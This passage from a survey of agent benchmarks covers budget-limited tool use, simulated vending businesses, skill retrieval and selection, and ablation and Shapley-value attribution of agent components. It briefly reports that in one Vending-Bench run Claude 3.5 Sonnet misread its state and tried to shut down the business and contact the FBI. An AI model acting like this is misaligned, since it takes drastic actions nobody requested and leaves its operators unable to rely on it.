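| GPT-5 nano, with INTENT | 76.0% | 100% | 29.2 |

Cost information helped a lot, but GPT-4.1 mini still went over budget in almost a third of its runs. Its average spending was 43.4, which is below the limit, so the average alone doesn't reveal these overruns.

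INTENT is a program that checks each tool call before the agent makes it. It simulates the rest of the run and divides the price of each simulated call by the estimated chance that the call will give the agent what it needs. A tool that costs 10 and works half the time counts as 20, to allow for retries. If the total exceeds the remaining budget, INTENT blocks the call and shows the agent the later calls from the simulation.

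Liu, Tian and colleagues also raised and lowered the prices of the tools in the reference solutions by up to 50%, leaving other prices unchanged. Success rates changed much more for agents that had only cost information than for agents with INTENT. An agent that manages resources well would switch to a substitute when a tool becomes expensive, but even a perfect agent would fail more often if no affordable substitute existed.

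A budget may also have to cover many tasks. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) measure the gain from a tool call as the model's score on a question with the tool minus its score without it. With a budget of K calls, the best choice is to use the tool on the K questions with the largest positive gains. They compare this with using it on the first K questions for which the model asks for the tool.

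More tool calls don't always improve an agent's answers. On questions about people, places and other entities, having to search the web improved GPT-OSS-120B's answers to 44% of the questions it had previously answered poorly or only moderately well, but worsened its answers to 32% of those it had answered well. GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without search, 0.86 when it always searched and 0.85 when it decided for itself. Choosing the better answer to each question afterwards would have given 0.94.

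That last figure exaggerates what good management could achieve. If a model answers twice and its scores vary at random, picking the better score each time will raise the average even if the tool is useless. Wu and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison, in which a small program used a model's internal activity to predict which questions the model couldn't answer without the tool. When tool calls were available for 40% of the questions, these predictions raised the score of one Qwen3-30B model from 0.74 to 0.78. However, the program could rank all the questions before any tool calls were made, whereas an agent that receives them one at a time has to guess what will come later.

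### Running a simulated business

Spending money well over several months is harder than choosing one cheap route, because early purchases limit what an agent can do later. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave agents a simulated vending machine and $500. The agents had to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and pay a $2 daily fee. The score was cash plus the value of unsold stock, so the test measures how well agents manage resources inside the task.

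Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model at the time, averaged $2,218 over five runs, but its worst run ended with $476. One person who tried the task ended with $844. The test's design has a flaw worth avoiding in newer tests. Each run ended after 2,000 messages rather than a set number of days, so an agent that used more messages per day had fewer days to earn money. The score therefore depends on how many messages the agent used per day as well as how well it managed the business.

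*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, October 2026) tests agents over a fixed period of 180 days. An agent runs 20 vending machines with 40,000 yuan and a catalog of 1,372 products. Orders take three days to reach a shared warehouse, and moving stock into a machine requires a visit that costs 35 yuan. Products expire, and the warehouse charges rent. Sales follow a model based on records from real vending machines. Five language models did three runs each, and a program with fixed rules for ordering and restocking served as a baseline.

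| Manager | Final assets, thousand yuan | Stock wasted | Product choice | Gain in yuan per dollar of model fees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 0.60% | 0.99 | 1,117 |
| Fixed rules | 211 | 0.17% | 1.03 | – |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 0.27% | 0.82 | 7,023 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 1.85% | 0.62 | 31,010 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 0.16% | 0.50 | 3,235 |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 0.60% | 0.66 | 1,920 |

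All 15 runs made money, but only GPT-6.1 Sol beat the fixed rules, and it did so in each of its runs. The product-choice score compares the expected profit from an agent's choice of products with the expected profit from a reference choice.

An agent can waste little stock without managing it well. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wasted the least, but its machines were completely empty a quarter of the time. It also had the smallest pricing losses, measured in yuan per machine per day given the stock it had, perhaps partly because a bad price loses little money when a machine is nearly empty. GPT-6.1 Sol had by far the largest pricing losses but still earned the most.

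DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is far ahead in the last column, which measures what the agents consumed. But an owner would probably choose GPT-6.1 Sol, which earned about 175,000 yuan more for roughly $240 (less than 2,000 yuan) in extra model fees. A ratio of gain to cost favors agents that spend very little, even when spending more would clearly pay off.

### Poor management or poor planning

An agent may waste resources because it ignores costs or because it can't work out a better plan. Tests with priced tools, such as CostBench, have trouble separating the two. A five-step task has 15 possible routes and an eight-step task has 127, assuming CostBench has a combined tool for every series of consecutive steps except the whole task. GPT-5 found the cheapest route in 96% of the shorter tasks but in less than 75% of the hardest ones. It may have given cost just as much weight in the harder tasks but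 failed to compare so many totals. To find out, a tester could list the routes with their total prices and ask the model to choose one. When prices changed without warning partway through a task, GPT-5's score fell to about 35%, but that score also depends on whether it noticed the change.

INTENT's results suggest that spending decisions were an obstacle, because GPT-4.1 mini's success more than doubled with no change to the model. However, INTENT had learned from records of earlier tool calls, and its warnings showed the agent where its plan was heading, so it supplied knowledge and help with planning as well as budget control. Running the agents on the same tasks without a spending limit would at least show which ones they could solve.

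Some of the failures in AutoVend look like mismanagement. Kimi K3 kept ordering the same bundle of 21 products, including one with no recent sales and 2,158 units already in the warehouse. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash paid 35 yuan to revisit a machine that had earned 5 yuan since the day before, and added four items. Shi and colleagues caution that these cases don't show how common such mistakes are. The four models that lost to the fixed-rule baseline also chose much worse products, which has more to do with understanding demand than with keeping track of stock. Giving every agent the baseline's product list would show how much of the gap comes from ordering and restocking.

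The worst runs in Vending-Bench often began when the agent misread the state of its business. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated an order as delivered when it hadn't arrived, failed to stock the machine, and eventually tried to close the business and contact the FBI. Even a good plan and a careful budget would have failed after that mistake. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between such breakdowns and the point at which the model's context filled up, so a full context is an unlikely explanation.

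## Testing how agents find and choose skills

An agent with a large skill library can't read every skill before it starts, because the text wouldn't fit into its context. It has to find a few likely skills, choose among them and use the ones it chose, and it can fail at any of these steps.

### From a folder to a finished task

Today, a skill is usually a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, templates or reference documents. Zhou, Wang and colleagues point out in *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) that a skill, unlike a tool alone, includes guidance on when and how the agent should use its tools and what to check afterwards.

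Odyssey's library had 223 skills. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted about two million in public collections, though some may be copies. That is too many to list in a prompt. *Toollery* (2026) estimates that listing a library of about 79,000 tools and skills would take roughly 43 million tokens per request.

Suppose an agent has to milk a cow and its library holds thousands of farming skills. The milking skill has to get through four stages, each with its own measure:

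- Retrieval: a search program returns a list of k candidates. Recall at k is the share of the right skills that appear on the list. If a task needs two skills and one is among the first five, recall at five is 50%.
- Selection: the agent reads the candidates' names and descriptions and chooses one, several or none. Selection precision is the share of the chosen skills that are right.
- Loading: the full instructions enter the model's context. The record of the run shows which skills the agent actually opened.
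- Use: the agent follows the instructions or adapts them. The measure is the gain in task success, meaning the success rate with skills minus the rate without.

Many agents select and load a skill in a single step, because they choose it by opening its file. Selection and loading are separate when a tester asks the agent to name skills without doing the task, or when the harness loads whatever the search returns.

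The chance that a task succeeds with the help of the right skill is a chain of conditional probabilities, where the bar means "given that":

P(found) × P(chosen | found) × P(loaded | chosen) × P(success | loaded).

An agent can also succeed without the skill. If c is the product of the first three terms, u the success rate with the right skill loaded and b the success rate otherwise, then

overall success = c × u + (1 − c) × b.

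Suppose the search finds the milking skill in 65% of runs, the agent chooses it in 80% of those, and it loads in 90% of the runs where it was chosen. Then c is 0.468. With u = 60% and b = 35%, the agent gets milk in 46.7% of runs. Raising the search's recall by 20 points, to 85%, increases success by less than four points, to 50.3%, because finding the skill helps only when the agent also chooses it, loads it and does better with it than without it. The formula assumes that a wrong skill does no harm, which often isn't true.

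### From supplied skills to a search among 34,000

In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (April 2026), Liu, Ji and colleagues took away an agent's help one piece at a time. They used 84 tasks from SkillsBench, where every task comes with "curated" skills that people wrote or picked for it. They also collected 34,198 public skills. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.6, which tried each task three times in each condition.

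| Condition | Success | Change | What the change isolates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent told to load all the curated skills | 55.4% | – | – |
| Curated skills supplied, agent decides | 51.2% | −4.2 | Deciding whether to load a skill |
| Distractors added, to make five skills in all | 43.5% | −7.7 | Telling the right skills from similar ones |
| Agent searches the 34,000 skills plus the curated ones | 40.1% | −3.4 | Finding the right skills |
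| Same search with the curated skills removed | 38.4% | −1.7 | Having skills made for the task |
| No skills | 35.4% | −3.0 | Having any skills |

The benefit of skills shrank from 20 points to 3. About 12 of the 17 points were lost in the first two steps, when the agent was still given every curated skill. It loaded all of them in 49% of runs when it could decide for itself, and in 31% once distractors were added. For this agent, choosing skills seems to have been a bigger problem than finding them.

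However, the size of each step depends on the order. Removing the curated skills lowered the score by only 1.7 points because the agent was already missing or ignoring many of them. Removing them first would have lowered it more. The smaller differences are also uncertain, since 1.7 points is about four runs out of 252.

Other models lost points at different steps. Kimi K2.5 scored about the same whether it was told to load the curated skills (38.5%) or left to decide (38.9%), while Qwen3.5 scored almost ten points higher when told to load them (41.2% against 31.6%). Each model ran in a different harness, so the difference may be due to the harnesses rather than the models.

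The best search had a recall at five of 65.5%, so about a third of the curated skills were missing from the top five results. In that search, Claude wrote its own queries and could search by keyword or meaning. Only the curated skills counted as correct, although some of the 34,000 others may have been just as useful.

Liu, Ji and colleagues also tried letting the agent attempt the task once and then rewrite the retrieved skills to suit it. The results are a warning against treating loading as a sign of success:

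| Model and library | Runs that loaded a skill | Success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with curated skills | 44% → 72% | 40.1% → 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, without curated skills | 16% → 61% | 38.4% → 37.9% |
| Kimi K2.5, with curated skills | 70% → 95% | 33.5% → 26.7% |

In all three settings the agent loaded skills much more often, but it completed more tasks in only one of them.

The curated skills may also contain most of the solution to a task. In one task, the agent must find which days a set of river stations flooded. The three skills provided explain how to download the water levels, where to find the flood thresholds and how to count the days, which is nearly the whole solution. Li and colleagues say that they rejected skills containing task-specific answers and required skills to suit a whole class of problems, but a skill can be general in form and still cover every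 step of one task. The top row of the first table would then partly measure how well an agent follows a plan that someone else wrote.

### Choosing on paper and choosing during a run

An agent that ignores a useful skill may not have recognized it, or may have recognized it but not used it. In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of picking skills for SkillsBench tasks. Each task's pool of 5 to 100 skills always included the right ones.

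In the first arm of the study, an embedding model, which turns text into vectors, ranked the skills by their similarity to the task. In the second, an agent named the skills it would use but didn't do the task. In the third, the agent did the task with the whole pool of skills available, and a program recorded which ones it opened. The arms were independent, so the agent in the third never saw the choices from the other two. The table gives percentages for pools of 5 and 100 skills. The agent results are averages over two agents, one using Gemini 3.1 Pro and the other GPT-5.4.

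| Other skills in the pool | Embedding model's top choice right | Named skills that were right | Opened skills that were right | Task success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 97.7 → 84.1 | 78.1 → 69.8 | 25.9 → 4.4 | 31.8 → 41.9 |
| Similar to the right ones | 70.5 → 53.4 | 53.1 → 43.7 | 34.5 → 3.7 | 41.7 → 39.6 |
| Dissimilar | 96.6 → 93.2 | 78.9 → 77.8 | 28.6 → 1.7 | 35.7 → 36.4 |

Picking from 5 similar skills was harder for both the embedding model and the agent than picking from 100 random ones, so a benchmark that fills its library with random skills will make selection look easier than it is.

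Across all three kinds of pool, the precision of actual use fell from 29.6% to 3.3%, while task success went from 36.4% to 39.3%. The fall in precision mostly means that the agents opened a lot of files. In the pools of 100, they still opened between 54% and 74% of the right skills. An agent that opens 30 skills, one of them right, has a precision of 3.3% but may have wasted only tokens.

Success may have held steady because the agents found what they needed among the files they opened, or because related skills served nearly as well. Skills may also have made little difference to these agents on these tasks, which one could check by running the agents without skills. Jiang and colleagues conclude that opening the right skill is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for success.

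### The gain from having skills

SkillsBench measures the last stage most directly. Li and colleagues ran 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks, three times with the curated skills and three times without. The average success rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%. Because a strong agent has less room to improve, they also report a normalized gain,

g = (success with skills − success without) / (1 − success without),

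which is the share of the possible improvement that the skills delivered. Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 41.1% to 48.2%, so its gain was 7.1 points out of a possible 58.9, or 12%. GPT-5.5 in the Codex harness rose from 46.8% to 66.5%, a normalized gain of 37%.

The gain also depends on the harness. Claude Opus 4.7 started from almost the same rate in Claude Code (43.0%) and OpenHands (42.1%), but gained 18.2 points in Claude Code and 11.1 in OpenHands.

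Li and colleagues found that discovering skills was usually not what limited agents' performance, which seems to contradict the results for Claude Opus 4.6 above. They counted a run as using skills if the agent opened any of the task's skills, which is easier than opening all of them. They also tested mostly newer models and included no distractors.

The average gain probably overstates how much skills help in general, because Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. *SkillRet* (Kang, Cho and Kim, 2026) reports that most public skills for software work brought little or no improvement on another benchmark, SWE-Skills-Bench.

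Skills lowered the success rate on 13 of the 87 tasks. The largest drop was 7.4 points, or only 4 of the 54 runs per condition, so some of these drops may be due to chance. But the records show that a skill can hurt by prescribing a needlessly heavy procedure or by replacing a better method that the agent would have used by default.

The tasks in SkillsBench also change between versions, so gains from different papers are not directly comparable. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) used 87 tasks and an earlier study used 86, but only 79 tasks appeared in both, and some of those had new instructions or skills in the 2026 paper.

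*Skill Following* (2026) pairs runs more closely, giving the agent the same task and random seed with and without a tool for searching skills. The pairing is meant to isolate the effect of the skills, but it can't fully do so because the two runs have different instructions, and once the text differs, the same seed no longer produces the same random choices. The coding library has only nine skills. Each search returns three and the agent may search three times, so the design tests how well the agent uses skills much more than how well it finds them.

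### Testing retrieval alone

Kang and colleagues built SkillRet to score the search for skills without running an agent. Claude Opus 4.6 received the names and descriptions of one to three skills and wrote a user request that needed all of them, without naming any. Programs, language models and three human reviewers then filtered the requests. The test has 4,392 requests and uses 6,006 of the benchmark's 16,129 skills.

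They report two measures besides recall. Completeness at ten is the share of requests for which every needed skill is among the first ten results. NDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain) is also higher when the right skills are nearer the top. Each right skill at rank i adds 1/log₂(i + 1), and the total is divided by the highest possible total. If only one skill is needed, NDCG is 1 when that skill ranks first and 0.5 when it ranks third.

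| Search method | Recall at 10 | Completeness at 10 | NDCG at 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keyword search | 59.4 | 44.6 | 51.7 |
| Best general embedding model | 76.2 | 61.6 | 70.3 |
| Best earlier model trained on skills | 78.2 | 62.7 | 73.5 |
| Large model trained on SkillRet's own data | 93.3 | 88.1 | 86.4 |

Finding the right skills is much harder when a request needs several. Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a small general model, found the skill for 83.8% of the requests that needed one, but found all three for only 1.8% of those that needed three. If it had missed each skill independently at the same rate, it would have found all three 59% of the time. A likely reason is that one vector has to represent the whole request, so the search returns many skills for one part and none for the others. An agent that first split the request and searched for each part might do better, but then the retrieval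 score would partly measure task decomposition.

Kang and colleagues added one of their trained retrieval models to a Claude Code agent, but good retrieval made almost no difference to its success. On 80 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, the agent succeeded in 65.5% of runs without retrieved skills and 65.8% with them, though the runs with skills cost 10% less. Liu, Ji and colleagues found that retrieval raised Claude Opus 4.6's success rate on the same benchmark from 57.7% to 61.4%. But GPT-5.4's rate fell from 52.8% to 48.3% when Zeng, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Group of Skills*, gave it a plain list of the most similar skills. On SkillsBench, where suitable skills exist, the same method raised GPT-5.4's rate from 25.3% to 34.0%. The first two studies both ran Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, but all three searched different libraries. Terminal-Bench has no skills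 of its own, so the benefit depends on what a library happens to contain.

*Skill Retrieval Augmentation for Agentic AI* (2026) introduces SRA-Bench, which separately scores retrieval, whether the agent takes up the skill, and whether it solves the task. It concludes that using skills at scale is more than a retrieval problem. In *SKILLBROWSER*, Ye, Jiang and Guo (2026) used this benchmark to test how the number of skill descriptions an agent sees affects whether it loads the right skill. On questions about mathematical theorems, Qwen3.6-Plus loaded the right skill 71.2% of the time with 4 descriptions and 7.1% with 512. The right skill was always on the list, so recall would have been perfect throughout.

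### Related but wrong

A skill can match the topic of a request and still be unsuitable. Suppose a user wants a map and a table of distances. One mapping skill returns both, while a very similar one calculates the distances but returns only the map. When measured by recall, the search succeeds if its results include the first skill, even if they also include the second.

Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Family, Wrong Skill*, built 890 such pairs and added two measures: the share of lists that contain the conflicting skill, and the share that contain the right skill without it. Four search models made for skills put the right skill in the top three for 90–94% of 1,235 requests. They also put the conflicting skill there for 34–39%, and only about 55% of the lists had the right skill without the conflicting one.

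The average combines types of request with very different results. For 774 requests that asked for a particular kind of evidence, such as a rule rather than a past case, the conflicting skill appeared in 10–12% of lists. For 411 requests from existing tasks, it appeared in 74–88% of lists and came first in 25–29%. These figures don't measure how common the problem is in real libraries, because Ding and colleagues made many of the conflicting skills by changing one relevant part and keeping the rest comparable. They also tested only the search, so an agent that read both skills carefully might still have chosen correctly.

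The Agent Planning Benchmark measures how irrelevant options affect a model's choice. Sun and colleagues added 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 tools that resembled the useful ones but didn't help to 150 whole-plan tasks and 150 next-step tasks. These are tools rather than skills, but the model chooses from descriptions in both cases. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with and without the added tools.

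| Model | Whole plans | Next steps | Irrelevant tools used in whole plans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 77.3 → 55.4 | 85.3 → 78.7 | 115 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3 → 67.0 | 86.7 → 85.7 | 50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.2 → 69.9 | 80.0 → 82.9 | 46 |
| GPT-4o | 26.7 → 21.4 | 73.3 → 69.6 | 77 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 32.7 → 31.2 | 72.0 → 72.5 | 108 |

Scores for whole plans fell more, as expected, since whole plans offer more chances to pick a wrong tool. Qwen3-VL-32B used almost as many irrelevant tools as GPT-5, but its score fell very little, probably because most of its plans were wrong to begin with. A small drop is therefore evidence of good selection only if the starting score was high.

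Wrong choices may not explain all of GPT-5's drop. If the count of 115 covers all 750 whole-plan cases, those tools could have caused at most 15% of the plans to fail, yet the score fell by 22 points. A longer list of tools may also harm a model's planning in other ways.

### Skills the model doesn't need

Even a relevant skill can distract a model that can already do the task. For each model, Ye, Jiang and Guo sorted SRA-Bench questions into two groups. The model needed a skill for questions it answered wrongly without one and correctly with the right one. It didn't need a skill for questions it answered correctly both times. The researchers then used the same search program to compare an agent that could choose when to search for skills with one that always received the search results.

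| Model | Needed: agent decides | Needed: always given | Not needed: agent decides | Not needed: always given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.1% | 67.1% | 95.2% | 85.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 85.3% | 77.1% | 98.2% | 95.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.2% | 72.4% | 98.8% | 93.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 26.2% | 74.5% | 97.4% | 93.7% |

When the harness always gave them skills, all four models did worse on questions they could already answer. Part of the loss would have happened anyway, since a model that answers a question correctly twice may get it wrong the third time, but that applies equally to both agents.

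When left to decide whether to search for a skill, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved far fewer of the questions that needed one, because they searched only about a third of the time. GPT-5.4-mini searched on 30% of the questions where it needed a skill and 45% of those where it didn't. For GLM-5.1, the figures were 84% and 88%, respectively. The different mixtures of questions in the two groups may explain some of this, but there is little sign that these models could identify which questions required a skill.

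Few of the tests described here would reveal this. In SkillRet, every request needs at least one skill, so a search that always returns ten results is not penalized for doing so. A test of skill selection should include tasks where the agent should load no skill. It should report how often the agent loads one anyway, and how often it fails to load one on the other tasks.

### Whose ability is it?

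When an embedding model does the searching, a retrieval score may have nothing to do with the language model under test. Figures from Liu, Ji and colleagues can be used to roughly separate the two models' contributions. Recall at five was 47.0% when the task description was used as the query for a search by meaning. It rose to 63.1% when Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the queries for the same kind of search and reviewed the results, so Claude contributed about 16 points. The same model can look good or poor at finding skills depending on the search tool the harness provides. With only keyword search, Claude's recall was 26.6%.

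The way skills are indexed and searched also affects which skill ranks first, even when the agent's model stays the same. *Toollery* reports that richer entries for each skill raised the share of requests with a right skill in first place from 55.3% to 92.0%, using the same keyword search. Ding and colleagues found that a program for reordering search results had been reading only the first 512 tokens of its input. In 302 of the 411 requests from existing tasks, this cut off the passage in which the two skills differed, so they looked identical. Raising the limit to 4,096 tokens reduced the share of these requests in which the wrong skill came first from 31.9% to 23.6%.

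A fixed search can also fail because the request doesn't mention what the agent will need. Ye, Jiang and Guo tested two models on a set of logic questions with a library of 16 skills. Both models picked the right skill at least 98% of the time when they could read the descriptions. The study's search program, given only the question, ranked that skill in its top five 31.7% of the time, about as often as picking five at random would. An agent given only those five would have seemed bad at choosing skills, when in fact the right one was usually missing.

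Odyssey's harness, which passes the five most similar skills to the actor, mixes these contributions in the same way. A fair comparison of models would keep the index and search program fixed and report how much each model's queries improve on a search with the plain task description. To measure selection, the tester would always include the right skill in the list, alongside similar ones. Developers can still use the combined score to measure how well the complete agent finds skills, but it doesn't measure the model alone.

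*SkillBuffBench* (2026) runs every model in each of four harnesses, with no skill, with a hand-picked skill and with a library from which the agent has to choose. Comparing the last two conditions for the same model in different harnesses would help show how much of the loss from having to choose a skill depends on the model and how much depends on the harness around it.

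## Replacing one component at a time

A developer can measure what a planner adds to an agent by changing only the planner and comparing success rates. Suppose an agent normally gets milk in 40% of runs. It succeeds in 25% of runs when the developer removes the planner, in 70% with a perfect plan, and in 45% when another model does the planning. The present planner then adds 15 percentage points, a perfect one would add 30 more, and switching to the other model would gain 5. None of these three differences can be calculated from the other two.

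### Removing, perfecting and swapping

Removing planning means different things in different harnesses. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a harness that prompts the model for a plan before its first action, stores the plan and shows it to the model again at every turn. To remove planning, they deleted the instructions, the reminders, the stored plan and the tool for updating it. The planning component raised the success rate with weaker models, because agents kept going long enough to attempt a repair. With stronger models, it changed the success rate very little but lowered the cost, mainly by reducing repeated checks.

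Supplying a perfect component, such as a correct plan or the right skill, works especially well in stages. *Is Micro Domain-Adaptive Pre-Training Effective for Real-World Operations?* (2026) compares a model's answers to technical questions without help, with the relevant facts, and with the conclusion that follows from those facts. If the facts help a lot, the model had trouble recalling them. If the conclusion then improves the answers much further, the model had trouble with the reasoning. Any remaining errors come from composing the answer.

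The help has to be complete, though. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B answered 55.4% of one type of planning question correctly on its own and 70.0% with complete evidence, but only 36.9% with partial evidence. A tester who mistook the partial evidence for complete evidence would have drawn the wrong conclusion about where the model was weak.

A tester can swap a component only if several models can fill that role. In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) had Qwen3-Coder-30B repair 500 software faults from SWE-bench Verified and changed only the source of the plan.

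| Who wrote the plan | Faults repaired |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B itself | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 49.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.2–56.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.8% |

The 15-point gain from Claude Sonnet 4.5 probably reflects skill at reading code as well as planning. Thangarajah and colleagues attribute it entirely to the quality of the plans. Only the plans changed, but the planner could spend up to 500 turns exploring the code before writing one. A strong planner may well have found the fault in that time and put the diagnosis in the plan. Sonnet's plans also did better than those of Opus, the stronger model. The researchers suggest that Sonnet's plans may have suited a small model better, although the gap is only 9 to 18 tasks out of 500 and could be partly luck.

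Swapping one model for an equally good one shows very little about how much a component matters. *PRISM* (2026) reports a success rate of 74% for an agent in a simulated environment with GPT-5.2 in both its memory and planning modules. The rate was 72% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the planner and 70% with it in the memory module. The two models may plan about equally well, so the small difference between planners doesn't show that planning hardly matters in these tasks.

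### When two components depend on each other

Odyssey's skill library can work out the prerequisites of a task, which a planner can also do. Imagine an agent for the cow task in which a developer can switch each of these on or off:

| Planner | Library handles prerequisites | Success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Off | Off | 20% |
| On | Off | 50% |
| Off | On | 60% |
| On | On | 60% |

Removing the planner from the complete agent doesn't lower success, and removing the library's mechanism lowers it by 10 points. The two losses total 10 points, although the components together raise success by 40. Removing one at a time understates their combined effect because each can largely make up for the loss of the other. Adding each one alone to the bare agent overstates it, with gains that total 70 points.

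If two components work only as a pair, removing each one separately exaggerates their value. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) describes a harness with a ledger and a file of lessons, running on a 9-billion-parameter model. On held-out tasks, adding the ledger alone made no measurable difference, while adding both raised the score by 0.092. Removing the lessons lowered the score by 0.076, and removing the ledger, along with some controls that relied on it, lowered it by 0.145. These losses add up to 0.221, more than twice what the pair contributed.

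Tuning can produce a similar mismatch without any interaction between the parts. Nguyen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?*, used a program to improve four parts of an agent's instructions on ALFWorld's household tasks. The gains from improving one part at a time added up to 16.4 points, but trying to improve all four together gained only 1.5. The program had to divide 64 practice runs among the four parts, which left too few to improve any of them, so the final instructions were identical to the original ones. The 1.5 points are therefore noise, and the experiment doesn't show how four well-tuned parts would work together.

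Many removal tests also start from a harness already tuned as a whole. *Harness^2* (2026) reports an average score of 80.8 for such a harness, 75.5 without its skills and 72.4 for the original version. According to the paper, removing the skills tests their value to the finished harness, rather than how well the other parts could have compensated if the harness had been tuned without them. A developer who had never written any skills might have put the same advice in the prompt and lost less than the 5.3 points measured here.

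### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, gives each component its average contribution over all combinations of the others. For component i in an agent with n components,

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S of components that doesn't include i. |S| is the number of components in the set, and v(S) is the agent's success rate with only those components. The second bracket is the gain from adding i to that set. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the share of all possible orders of adding the components in which exactly the members of S come before i.

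With two components, the planner comes first in half of the orders and second in the other half. In the cow example, its value is

½ × (50 − 20) + ½ × (60 − 60) = 15 points,

and the value of the library's mechanism is

½ × (60 − 20) + ½ × (60 − 50) = 25 points.

The two values add up to 40 points, the whole gain. This is always true of Shapley values, however the components interact.

The Shapley value divides credit among components, but the simple removal test is the right measure for deciding what to remove. A developer whose library already handles prerequisites could drop this planner without losing any performance, even though its Shapley value is 15 points.

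The calculation also requires many runs, because n components have 2ⁿ combinations. Four components need 16 sets of runs, and ten need 1,024. *SkillShapley* (2026) applies the method to the parts of a written skill and finds that deleting the parts with the highest Shapley values harms performance faster than deleting those ranked highest by simple removal. This result supports the method, but the test is fairly easy to pass, because calculating exact Shapley values already requires measuring every combination, including those that remain after the deletions.

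### CapaBench

In *Who's the MVP?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used Shapley values to compare language models in an agent with four modules. The planning module splits the task into steps, the reasoning module works out what to do next, the action module turns this into a command, and the reflection module comments when something has gone wrong. Their benchmark, CapaBench, has more than 1,500 tasks, from online shopping to formal proofs.

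Llama-3-8B, a small and weak model, runs all four modules by default. To test another model, Yang and colleagues put it into each of the 16 combinations of modules and left Llama in the rest. They never removed a module, so a planning value measures how much better the tested model did than Llama in that role. A model that planned no better than Llama would get a value near zero, no matter how important planning was.

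The nine tested models date from 2024 or earlier. The table shows the values for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three types of task, in percentage points.

| Task | Planning | Reasoning | Action | Reflection | Total gain over Llama-3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operating system | 7.8 | 45.8 | 7.1 | −0.8 | 59.8 |
| Mathematics | 3.8 | 13.1 | 44.2 | 4.2 | 65.4 |
| Formal proofs | 1.2 | 5.7 | 66.0 | 6.9 | 79.8 |

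On the operating-system tasks, success rose from 0.98% with Llama in every module to 60.78% with Claude in every module. The modules' unrounded values (0.0777, 0.4578, 0.0705 and −0.0079) add up to 0.5981, which matches the gain of 59.8 points. This confirms the arithmetic, but the sum would be the same if the modules were misnamed.

The module names can also mislead. In the operating-system tasks, the prompt for the reasoning module asks for specific commands with their parameters, and the prompt for the action module asks the model to follow that reasoning faithfully. Choosing the command therefore counts as reasoning, which leaves little for the action module to do. Yang and colleagues attribute the low action value to the familiar format of terminal commands, which probably also contributed. These results don't show that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was much better at reasoning than at acting.

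The reflection module had few chances to improve the results. In the operating-system tasks, it ran only after a command had failed or, in tasks with the version-control program git, after two commands in a row had changed nothing. Yang and colleagues add that success rates are a poor measure of how good a reflection is.

The algebra results show why it was necessary to test all the combinations of components. Llama alone solved 21.6% of the problems. Replacing only its planner with Claude lowered this to 18.4%, while replacing the planner, reasoner and actor raised it to 78.0%. The small drop could be chance, but it's also possible that Claude's plans were good and Llama couldn't carry them out.

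The values are a useful but unreliable guide to assembling an agent. If they identify the best model for each module, an agent assembled from the highest-scoring models should beat any single model. Yang and colleagues built such agents for seven types of task. The agents beat the best single model on four types, scoring 43.3% against 37.5% in online shopping, for example. They equalled it on two and did worse in mathematics, where the combined agent solved 83.8% of problems and Qwen2.5-32B alone solved 86.6%.

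### A different baseline

Because every value is a comparison with Llama, a different default model could change the results. Yang and colleagues repeated one type of task, robot cooperation, with GPT-3.5 as the default. For each pair of tested models, they checked whether the same model still had the higher value. Two unrelated rankings would agree on half of the pairs on average.

| Module | Pairs in the same order |
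| --- | --- |
| Reasoning | 91.67% |
| Action | 86.11% |
| Planning | 72.22% |
| Reflection | 58.33% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that their framework is robust for most modules. This seems right for reasoning and action, but less certain for reflection and planning. The percentages fit the 36 possible pairs of nine models, so the rankings agreed on 21 pairs for reflection and 26 for planning, where chance would give 18. Two random rankings of nine models would agree on at least 21 pairs about 31% of the time, and on at least 26 about 6% of the time.

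With Llama as the default, the reflection values ranged only from −1.2 to 1.7 points, so tiny changes could reorder the models. I wouldn't use these values to choose a model for reflection, and I would be cautious about using them for planning.

### Five components in 32 combinations

CapaBench swaps models within fixed modules, whereas Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, kept the model fixed and switched five components on and off: planning, tool use, memory, a format for structured reasoning, and reflection. Each component was a block of text in the prompt. The planning block, for example, was an instruction to consider before each action what information was still needed and how to find it. Liu ran all 32 combinations on 100 questions from HotpotQA, with at most four steps per question, and scored the answers from 0 to 1.

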